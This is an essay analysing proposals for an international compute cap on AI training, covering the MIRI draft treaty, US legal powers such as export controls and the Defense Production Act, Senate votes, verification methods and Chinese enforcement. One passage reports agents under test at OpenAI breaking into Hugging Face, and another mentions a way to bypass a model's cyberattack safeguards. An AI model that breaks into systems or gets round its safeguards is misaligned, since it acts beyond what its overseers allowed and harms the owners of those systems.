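In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty for doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and report and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 operations.

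These limits are strict. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the cap is about a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

To enforce the cap, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. But the chip limit has to be this low because an owner could combine many undeclared clusters into a large one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.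 At the same 40 percent speed, 140,000 H100s in one place could pass the cap in about five hours.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A cap on compute alone would weaken as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after about three years a company could match GPT-4 while staying within the cap.

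The research ban is probably the hardest part for the United States to accept. It would restrict what scientists may study and publish, which the First Amendment protects. Senate approval would not solve this, because constitutional rights prevail over treaties in American courts. The ban would also be hard to verify, since a few people can work out a better training method without using many chips. The draft relies on interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, but whistleblower protection may not work as well in China as in the United States.

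A member could leave the agreement on a year's notice, on much the same grounds as under New START, but during that year it would have to help the coalition confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. The remaining members could use force against any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had ever joined. These terms address what happens after a party gives notice, which arms control treaties leave open. They also make the draft much harder to sign. A US president would have to accept that leaving might expose American data centres to attack, and a senator could fairly question whether the agreement gave members a real right to withdraw.

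The agreement would need both the United States and China at the start. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would not sell chips to outsiders. Scher and his colleagues thought the limits would have been enough in November 2025 but warned that progress in AI could weaken them. They also conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### A conditional pause

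*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a treaty that would allow training runs above a compute threshold but require developers to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it considered the risks unacceptable.

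| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Banned | Allowed under audit |
| What triggers a halt | The size of the run | A judgment that the risk is too high |
| Research on better training methods | Partly banned | Allowed |
| What the other side must verify | Chips, their use and research | That audits are honest and pauses take effect |

The conditional treaty would be much easier to sign because neither government has to give up anything immediately. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when a risk is unacceptable. If the American institute decides for American companies, China has to trust an agency that answers to the US president. If the whole network decides, American companies would have to stop when foreign officials told them to, which many senators would reject. The institutes could also disagree. A numerical cap such as 10^24 is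 crude, but officials can check a training run against it without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. A treaty might combine the two, with a cap that applies automatically unless both governments agree to raise it after an audit.

### Two calls for international control

In September 2025, at a UN meeting in New York, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI risks nobody should be allowed to take, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories. Barten and the head of MIRI also signed, as did Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*.

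The English version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for an international agreement, while the French version asks for a *political* one. The French wording suits the deadline better, because the call gave governments about fifteen months, very little time to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. A political commitment could have met the deadline and, like the 2015 Iran deal, still included strict inspections. With less than a month left, governments have agreed on no such red lines in either form. Semafor had thought it unlikely that the United States and China would act.

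A year later, Finland and Norway led governments in an appeal of their own. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

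The text is more cautious than The Jakarta Post's description of the leaders as urging binding safety measures. The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and on governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also call on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting rather than a halt, and the leaders did not define the thresholds or promise to stop anything themselves.

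Critics proposed different next steps. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants governments to enforce existing laws instead, with heavy fines or prison for executives. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls on governments to press companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, where he directs policy, Brakel also urges investment in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. The two approaches are compatible. European law already covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, but it would do little about models they train and use only in China. A deal between the United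 States and China could cover those models.

The signatories could do some useful work without the United States and China. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, argues that other countries should help define "AI incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions between themselves. Some signatories also have leverage over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

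Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training, but did not agree on when they would have to use them. The US and Chinese governments again did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

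### Whether a training cap counts as arms control

A US president who wanted to accept a compute cap without Congress would have to deal with section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code. This 1961 statute forbids any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. Nixon satisfied it with a joint resolution for the Interim Agreement on missiles.

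A cap on all large training runs in the United States would apply to the Pentagon's runs as well as those of companies. The armed forces also buy AI from these companies, so the cap would leave them with weaker systems even if they trained nothing themselves. Frontier models can also attack computers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If a model can do this without instructions, a military could presumably use it as a weapon. The same 1961 act defines arms control as covering armaments "of all kinds", which suggests that Congress did not want presidents to escape the rule by pointing to a new technology.

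The opposing argument is that a private company's language model, which most users use to write emails or software, is not part of the "Armed Forces or armaments of the United States". If every civilian technology that helps the military counted as an armament, the statute would also cover limits on steel, satellites and ordinary computer chips, and presidents would need Congress for a large share of their economic agreements.

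The second argument seems better for a cap that covers only companies, and the first seems better for one that covers the armed forces, at least if the military would otherwise train models above the cap. A president could therefore try to avoid the statute by exempting military training. But China would be unlikely to accept an exemption that let the Pentagon train models that American companies could not, and the United States would object just as strongly to an exemption for the Chinese army.

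The president might have two other ways around the statute. The first is to make a political commitment, which does not "obligate" the United States in law. That is why the statute did not stop George H. W. Bush from giving up thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. The second is to claim to be acting under the Constitution rather than an act of Congress, but this reading would leave the statute with little effect, and Congress would surely contest it. In any case, the statute requires only an ordinary law, which a binding cap would probably need anyway to restrain private companies.

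### Counting to 67

Democrats will control 56 seats in the Senate and Republicans 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The Alaska race was the last to be decided, and the new Senate meets in January 2027. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote.

| Step in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Democrats needed if all Republicans vote yes |
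|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an Article II treaty | 67 | 11 | 23 |
| End debate on a bill | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Pass the bill | 51 | 0 | 7 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 23 |

The election made a treaty somewhat easier for a Democratic president to pass, but no Democrat will take office before January 2029, and voters will choose a third of the Senate again before then. A treaty could get the eleven Republican votes it would need, since thirteen Republicans voted for New START in 2010. But New START continued a kind of arms control that Republican presidents had started, and a cap on AI training has no such history.

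Until 2029 only Trump can send the Senate a treaty. Before his September summit with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune. The Senate could pass a resolution in favour of a cap, but it cannot make him negotiate one. If he changed his mind, most Republicans would probably follow him, and he might find the 23 Democrats he needed more easily than a Democratic president would find 11 Republicans. Those Democrats would be giving a president they oppose a major success, but some of them already want limits on AI. A bill would need only 16 Democrats to end debate in the Senate, though it would also need a majority in the House. Getting 67 votes for a treaty therefore depends much more on the president than on the November results.

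### Whether verification would take longer than ratification

How soon inspectors could check a compute cap depends on how much access the two governments gave them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, concludes that many of the ideal technical methods do not work yet, but that physical inspection can often substitute for them. Inspectors living at a data centre could count its chips, measure its power use and check how its machines are connected. They could do much of this with existing equipment, so the two governments could perhaps hire and train enough inspectors in ten months, the time New START took to enter into force.

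This method is fast because it is intrusive. An inspector with access to the machines might learn how a company trains its models, or help steal one. The companies would resist, and so would both governments, which already accuse each other of stealing technology.

Less intrusive methods would take longer. A 2025 verification report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes security features built into AI chips and monitoring devices attached to them. Either could confirm what a chip was doing without revealing the model. The attached devices could work with existing chips, but each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with them.

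Built-in features would be slower still, because they work only in new chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled about every ten months. If this continues and every chip sold from a certain date has the feature, half of the world's computing power would have it after ten months and 90 percent after 33 months. Designing the feature and putting it into production might take another two years, bringing the total to between four and five years. The median time for bringing a bilateral arms control treaty into force is twelve months.

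Even the remaining 10 percent would be a problem under a cap as low as MIRI's, since the owner of a small share of the world's chips could exceed the cap within hours. Inspectors would have to find the old chips and watch or destroy them. A higher cap would be easier to verify, because a secret run above it would need more chips for longer, but it would allow more capable models.

Verification would probably take longer to prepare than ratification, unless both sides accepted intrusive inspections. The Senate might also refuse to vote until it had seen the methods work, as it did with the Threshold Test Ban. The US and Soviet governments spent 31 months negotiating new verification terms for that treaty, even with decades of research on measuring explosions to draw on. Research on verifying AI training is only a few years old. But the United States, China or any government that signed the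 September call could fund and test verification hardware without waiting for a treaty.

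## Enforcing an agreement on private developers without new legislation

If the president promised China a compute cap in a sole executive agreement, inspectors might catch a company exceeding it, but the agreement would bind only the two governments. If an American company with its own data centre and only American staff started a training run above the cap, the United States would be breaking its promise to China, but the company would not be breaking American law unless the president had found an existing law that covered the run.

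### Whether courts would apply the cap directly

An agreement is self-executing if American courts can apply it without a further statute. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty required Texas police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen accused of murder, that he could ask his consulate for help. They did not, and a court sentenced him to death. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and about fifty others, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held six to three that they did not have to, and Texas executed Medellín a few months later.

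The justices accepted that the international judgment bound the United States. But they read the UN Charter's statement that each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments as a promise that the government would act later, which judges could not enforce. They also held that a president cannot turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress.

A compute cap would probably have the same weakness, since it would most naturally be worded to require each government to ensure that no company exceeds it. Negotiators could instead word the cap to apply directly to developers. Courts have occasionally given a sole executive agreement direct effect, as in 1937, when the Supreme Court let the federal government claim a Russian company's deposit with a New York banker. But that agreement transferred a claim to existing money, whereas a cap would create a new duty. Prosecutors could not charge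 a company with breaching that duty, because only Congress can create federal crimes.

### What a president can order alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman had the government seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has guided courts ever since. He wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress opposes it, and that the outcome is uncertain when Congress has been silent. Truman's case was weaker because Congress had considered a power to seize factories in 1947 and had decided not to grant it.

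Congress has passed no law on compute caps. A developer's lawyers would point to AI bills that Congress has failed to pass, and the government would answer that failing to pass a bill does not amount to rejecting it.

The most helpful precedent for a president is *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, from 1981. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had promised in an executive agreement to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. An engineering company with a claim against Iran sued to block this and lost. The Supreme Court found that an emergency powers statute let the president release Iran's frozen assets. It found no statute that let him suspend the lawsuits, but upheld the suspension because presidents had settled such claims for well over a century and Congress had accepted the practice.

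An executive agreement can deprive a private company of something valuable without a vote in Congress. But no president has used one to stop companies from doing research in the United States, so Congress has had no chance to accept the practice. The president would therefore need to rely on an existing statute.

### Reports and rationing under the Defense Production Act

Five kinds of existing power might help. The table shows what each could do in the example and which developers could escape it.

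| Power | What the president could require | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training runs; possibly rationing of chips | Developers that train abroad |
| Export control law | Licences to send chips or models abroad, or to share them with foreigners | Developers that train at home with American staff |
| Emergency economic powers | An end to dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | Developers with no foreign money or partners |
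| Procurement conditions | Respect for the cap in return for federal contracts | Developers that can do without those contracts |
| Negotiated security agreements | Whatever the company accepts | Developers that need nothing from the government |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is most useful for collecting information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and no major developer challenged the requirement in court before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could restore the requirement quickly. Sharing the reports with China would be harder, because the act protects information that companies submit in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

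A president might also try to use the act to impose the cap itself. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, and an order could in theory forbid anyone to use more than a certain number of chips in one training run. But Congress wrote the act to get the military what it needs. Before controlling a civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. AI chips may well be scarce and essential, but the president would be keeping them out of a training run without needing them for anything else. A court could easily conclude that this is not what Congress meant. Most of the act also expires every few years unless Congress renews it.

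### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Export control law has recently proved the fastest way to restrain a developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

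The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, usually naming particular customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), nobody had used one this broadly before.

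The legal basis was weak in at least two places. The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, cited a rule on military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but the order covered all foreigners. The letter also treated using a model as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch", because a user sees the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce had long told cloud computing companies that their services were not exports. The best counterargument is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a large number of those answers. But export rules also exclude the finished version of a program from this kind of control inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

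Rozenshtein was more favorable to the government and called its authority plausible, but he wrote the day before the letter became public. He thought the case for authority over model weights and specific dangerous answers was strongest, and the case for authority over all use of a model was doubtful.

A software company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so the lawsuit may never produce a ruling on the main question. Such cases are hard to bring because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A developer would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statute.

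In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

A president could use the same pressure to enforce a compute cap, by threatening the foreign sales of any developer that exceeded it. Most large developers earn a great deal abroad, and Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours. But the letter did not stop Anthropic from training anything. A company willing to give up foreign customers and foreign staff for a while could have carried on, and a company close to a major breakthrough might be willing to do so. Lutnick also removed the controls after 18 days with another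 letter, which would give Beijing little reason to rely on them.

### The Commerce rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that many chips would reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in less than six weeks.

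The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in, say, Malaysia starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its operator needs an American licence, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the centre won't answer, Commerce will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also applies to an intermediary that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

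With a few changes, export controls could close one gap in a compute cap. The Commerce Department could require a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that hosts a training run above the limit, whoever the customer is. This would stop an American developer from avoiding the cap by renting a data centre in Brazil, but not from building one in Texas, which involves no export.

The rule could also be challenged in court. It departs from the export control agency's earlier guidance on cloud computing, and the agency had supported a bill to widen its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 but which has not become law. For these reasons, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency has authority for everything in the rule. Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading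 of an unclear statute since 2024, so a judge would give little weight to the agency's changed position.

Officials have used export controls to keep American technology from China. To enforce a compute cap with the same powers, they would have to argue that restraining American companies under a deal with China protects American security. That is a good argument if uncontrolled AI endangers both countries, but no agency has yet had to make it in court.

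### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which was used to release Iran's assets, lets a president block or prohibit many transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, a term courts have interpreted broadly. A president could try to use the act against a developer with large foreign investors, but it would not apply to an American company that trains a model on its own chips with American money.

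In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the act does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling has little direct effect on a compute cap, because the act mentions prohibiting transactions but not tariffs. The reasoning matters more, because three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A limit on the country's fastest-growing industry would surely count as such a decision. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign policy and national security. His view would apply more naturally to a compute cap agreed with China than to a tariff, which is a tax.

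The act also protects "informational materials" such as publications and films from most controls. The company that sued in June argued that Fable and its answers belong in this category. The argument is weaker for a training run, because nobody has yet received information from the model.

### Contracts and negotiated agreements

The government could refuse to buy AI from any developer that exceeded the cap. This needs little new authority if the condition concerns the product the government is buying. The government's authority is more doubtful when officials use contracts to control the rest of a company's business. When President Biden required federal contractors to vaccinate their staff in 2021, several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his procurement powers, although another court disagreed.

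The one recent test of this method on a frontier developer did not go well for the government. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court, and released its most capable models four months later. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers can evidently afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

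Negotiated security agreements are firmer. CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, can make its approval conditional on a binding agreement with the company. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former CFIUS staff member for Homeland Security News Wire, explains that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A developer seeking foreign investment could commit to the cap in such an agreement. But CFIUS has this power only when a foreign investor is involved, and a company could challenge a condition unrelated to that investor.

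Outside CFIUS, the government has mostly relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). That month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August, officials met the leading developers about a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Even if such arrangements work domestically, Beijing cannot rely on commitments it has not seen.

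### The White House Accord

The administration's most visible alternative to regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord creates no legal duty. It says "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls, none of which limits the size of a training run. The layers are internal monitoring of models, a team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

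The former CFIUS official points out that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise containing them. He finds "will" only where the companies say that they "will meet regularly" to set standards. This is slightly unfair, because the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signatories call the controls critical and say that their companies "are committed to doing this". They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

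The Accord has since become more specific. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Some of the wording is still noncommittal, since companies "will aim to have" their board committees meet by that date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method.

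A voluntary cap following the same model could start within days. The auditors who already check a company's controls might also be able to confirm how much compute it used. But a developer that never signed would be free to exceed the cap, and the signatories would then have a strong reason to leave. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies outside the Accord. That could matter in a lawsuit after an accident, but exceeding a cap does not by itself injure anyone who could sue.

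Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree among themselves to limit output risk an antitrust case. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement made under its procedures. The government used these procedures for medical supplies during the pandemic. A president could perhaps use the Act to protect developers that agreed to a common cap, as long as the government sponsored and supervised the agreement.

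### What a statute would add

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it had no law that applied the treaty to private companies. Congress passed one, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, eighteen months later in October 1998, and inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. The act makes it a crime for anyone to develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. Companies must report on certain chemicals and admit international inspectors. If an owner refuses an inspection, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. The act also protects trade secrets.

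A statute could define a training run, set penalties, provide for warrants, fund an agency to check compliance, and end the compute cap automatically if China stopped complying. None of the existing powers could do all of this. But Congress can weaken an agreement in the law that implements it. The 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the Convention does not contain. If Congress added the same clause to a law on AI, China would probably insist on an equivalent exception for itself.

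None of the AI bills before Congress is likely to pass soon. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a department could enforce an agreement with China, though the ban would not depend on one. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how it defined superintelligence. Since 29 September an executive order has had federal agencies use "super intelligence" to mean what the law calls artificial intelligence, so a ban that relied on the government's current vocabulary would also cover ordinary software such as spam filters.

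TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a narrower bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident. This power would help in an emergency, but an ordinary training run above a cap would not trigger it. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

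### Chinese control of AI companies

China's written rules on AI are also poorly suited to enforcing a compute cap. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and, in many cases, pass a security assessment first. But these rules concern the content that models generate for the public, and they exclude models that companies don't offer to the public, so a developer could train a model of any size without breaking them.

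Chinese officials depend less on written rules. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The Party has committees inside most large companies, and state bodies own small but influential stakes in some of them. A developer ordered not to start a training run would have little hope of overturning the order in court. Xi could therefore put a cap into effect much faster than an American president could.

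Compliance is less certain than this suggests. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses many machines and a lot of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20 percent by September. The July estimate was probably too low, because miners had disguised their locations. A frontier training run is harder to scatter than mining because it needs thousands of closely connected chips. But the miners still needed a lot of electricity, and some local officials presumably chose to ignore them.

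The same informal control makes China harder to observe. The press had Commerce's secret letter to Anthropic within four days, and a company had sued within eleven. A Chinese order of this kind might never become public, and neither might a later order to ignore it. Several Chinese developers do publish more about their training than American companies do. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it gave the model's size and the amount of training data, which is enough to calculate that training used about 3 × 10^24 operations. But a company that had exceeded a cap would be very unlikely to publish those numbers.

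If American intelligence found a large secret training run in China, officials would probably assume that Beijing had approved it, and they might be wrong, as the Bitcoin miners show. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about Washington. They already complain that it puts its own laws above its promises. If a judge in Texas allowed an American company to exceed the cap, they might not believe the president's explanation.

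## Whether treaties outlast executive agreements

In a 2019 article, Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko examined thirty years of mostly ordinary agreements and found that Article II treaties last longer than executive agreements. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved by wide margins and abandoned promises that were never submitted to it, but these famous cases are unusual, so they can't show which kind of agreement usually lasts longer.

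### How Nyarko measured durability

Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements that bind the United States. According to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), Nyarko's sample was the agreements on that list that the country signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. He treated an agreement as over once it no longer appeared on the list.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can also estimate the chance that an agreement in force at the start of a year will end during that year. It can include agreements that haven't ended, because it counts the years they have lasted so far without guessing when they will end.

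Treaties still lasted significantly longer than executive agreements after Nyarko adjusted for the partner country, the subject, the president and how much of Congress the opposition controlled. The adjustments address the possibility that treaties last longer only because they are more common with close allies or on settled subjects. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a summary by his publisher, Cambridge University Press, stresses the comparison with congressional-executive agreements, the closest substitute for treaties. It concludes that without treaties, the United States would lose a way of showing other countries how serious a promise is.

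The finding depends on why agreements left the list, which does not give reasons. The United States or the other party may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011 and added inspections, yet the Moscow Treaty would look the same on the list as a treaty that a president had abandoned. An agreement that nobody obeys can also stay listed for decades. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine calls such agreements "zombie pacts" and warns against treating duration as a measure of reliability.

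Koremenos's main objection is that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. Suppose that every treaty is open-ended, half of all executive agreements have five-year terms, and no government breaks or withdraws from any agreement. After six years, all the treaties would still be in force, but only half of the executive agreements would be.

Some executive agreements end and are replaced while the cooperation continues. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on sales of surplus American farm goods, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's measure makes this series look like repeated failure. In a random sample of 76 agreements that included the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to last for a fixed period.

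A fixed term can make a deal possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept quotas that would expire. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Likewise, if China were behind in computing power but expected to catch up, it might more readily accept a compute cap with an end date.

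Nyarko responds that governments sometimes choose a short term because they doubt the other side will keep its word. That must be true of some agreements, but it hardly explains the ones on farm goods. Without data on intended duration, his study cannot show how much of the gap reflects reliability.

### Which agreements become treaties

A president knows a good deal about an agreement before choosing its legal form. One who expects it to last has more reason to spend months seeking Senate approval, and may do so only when the votes look safe. Treaties would then outlast executive agreements even if the Senate vote had no effect. Nyarko adjusts for traits that a researcher can look up, such as the partner country, but not for what the president privately expected. He does not claim that the treaty form causes agreements to last.

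The bias may not always favour treaties. Swaine suggests that senators insist on a vote mainly when an agreement carries large benefits or costs. In arms control, those are often the agreements a later president most wants to leave.

The sample also leaves out treaties that never took effect, such as START II. This omission matters a good deal to a president choosing a form today. Suppose a treaty would last ten years but has a one-in-five chance of taking effect, while an executive agreement would last four years and is certain to take effect. The treaty would then provide two years of limits on average, compared with four for the executive agreement. These numbers are invented, but whenever the Senate is likely to reject a treaty, an executive agreement can provide more years of limits on average, even if the treaty would last longer once in force.

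Even a perfect version of the study would offer little evidence about arms limits between rivals. Only four treaties from those years capped Washington's and Moscow's nuclear forces and took effect: the INF Treaty, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START. The two governments' executive agreements from the same period mostly covered other matters, such as notice of missile launches, so they are not comparable to these treaties. There were no arms limits with China. Because *Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements, the study also omits political commitments, the form that Washington and Beijing have used for AI.

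### A costly vote as a signal

Signalling theory suggests that the treaty form might matter because asking legislators for approval gives the other country some evidence that a president means to keep the agreement. Setear, in *The President’s Rational Choice of a Treaty’s Preratification Pathway*, points out that a president who asks for approval risks delay, changes to the text and defeat. Those risks may be worth taking for a president who means to keep the agreement, but one who plans to break it soon would gain little from taking them.

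*The President and International Commitments* (Martin, 2003) builds a model on the same idea and predicts that presidents will use treaties for the agreements with the highest benefits, since those justify the burden of the signal. Martin tested this on American agreements from 1980 to 1999. Her model contradicts the view, common in purely domestic explanations, that more reliable governments should make more of their agreements as treaties.

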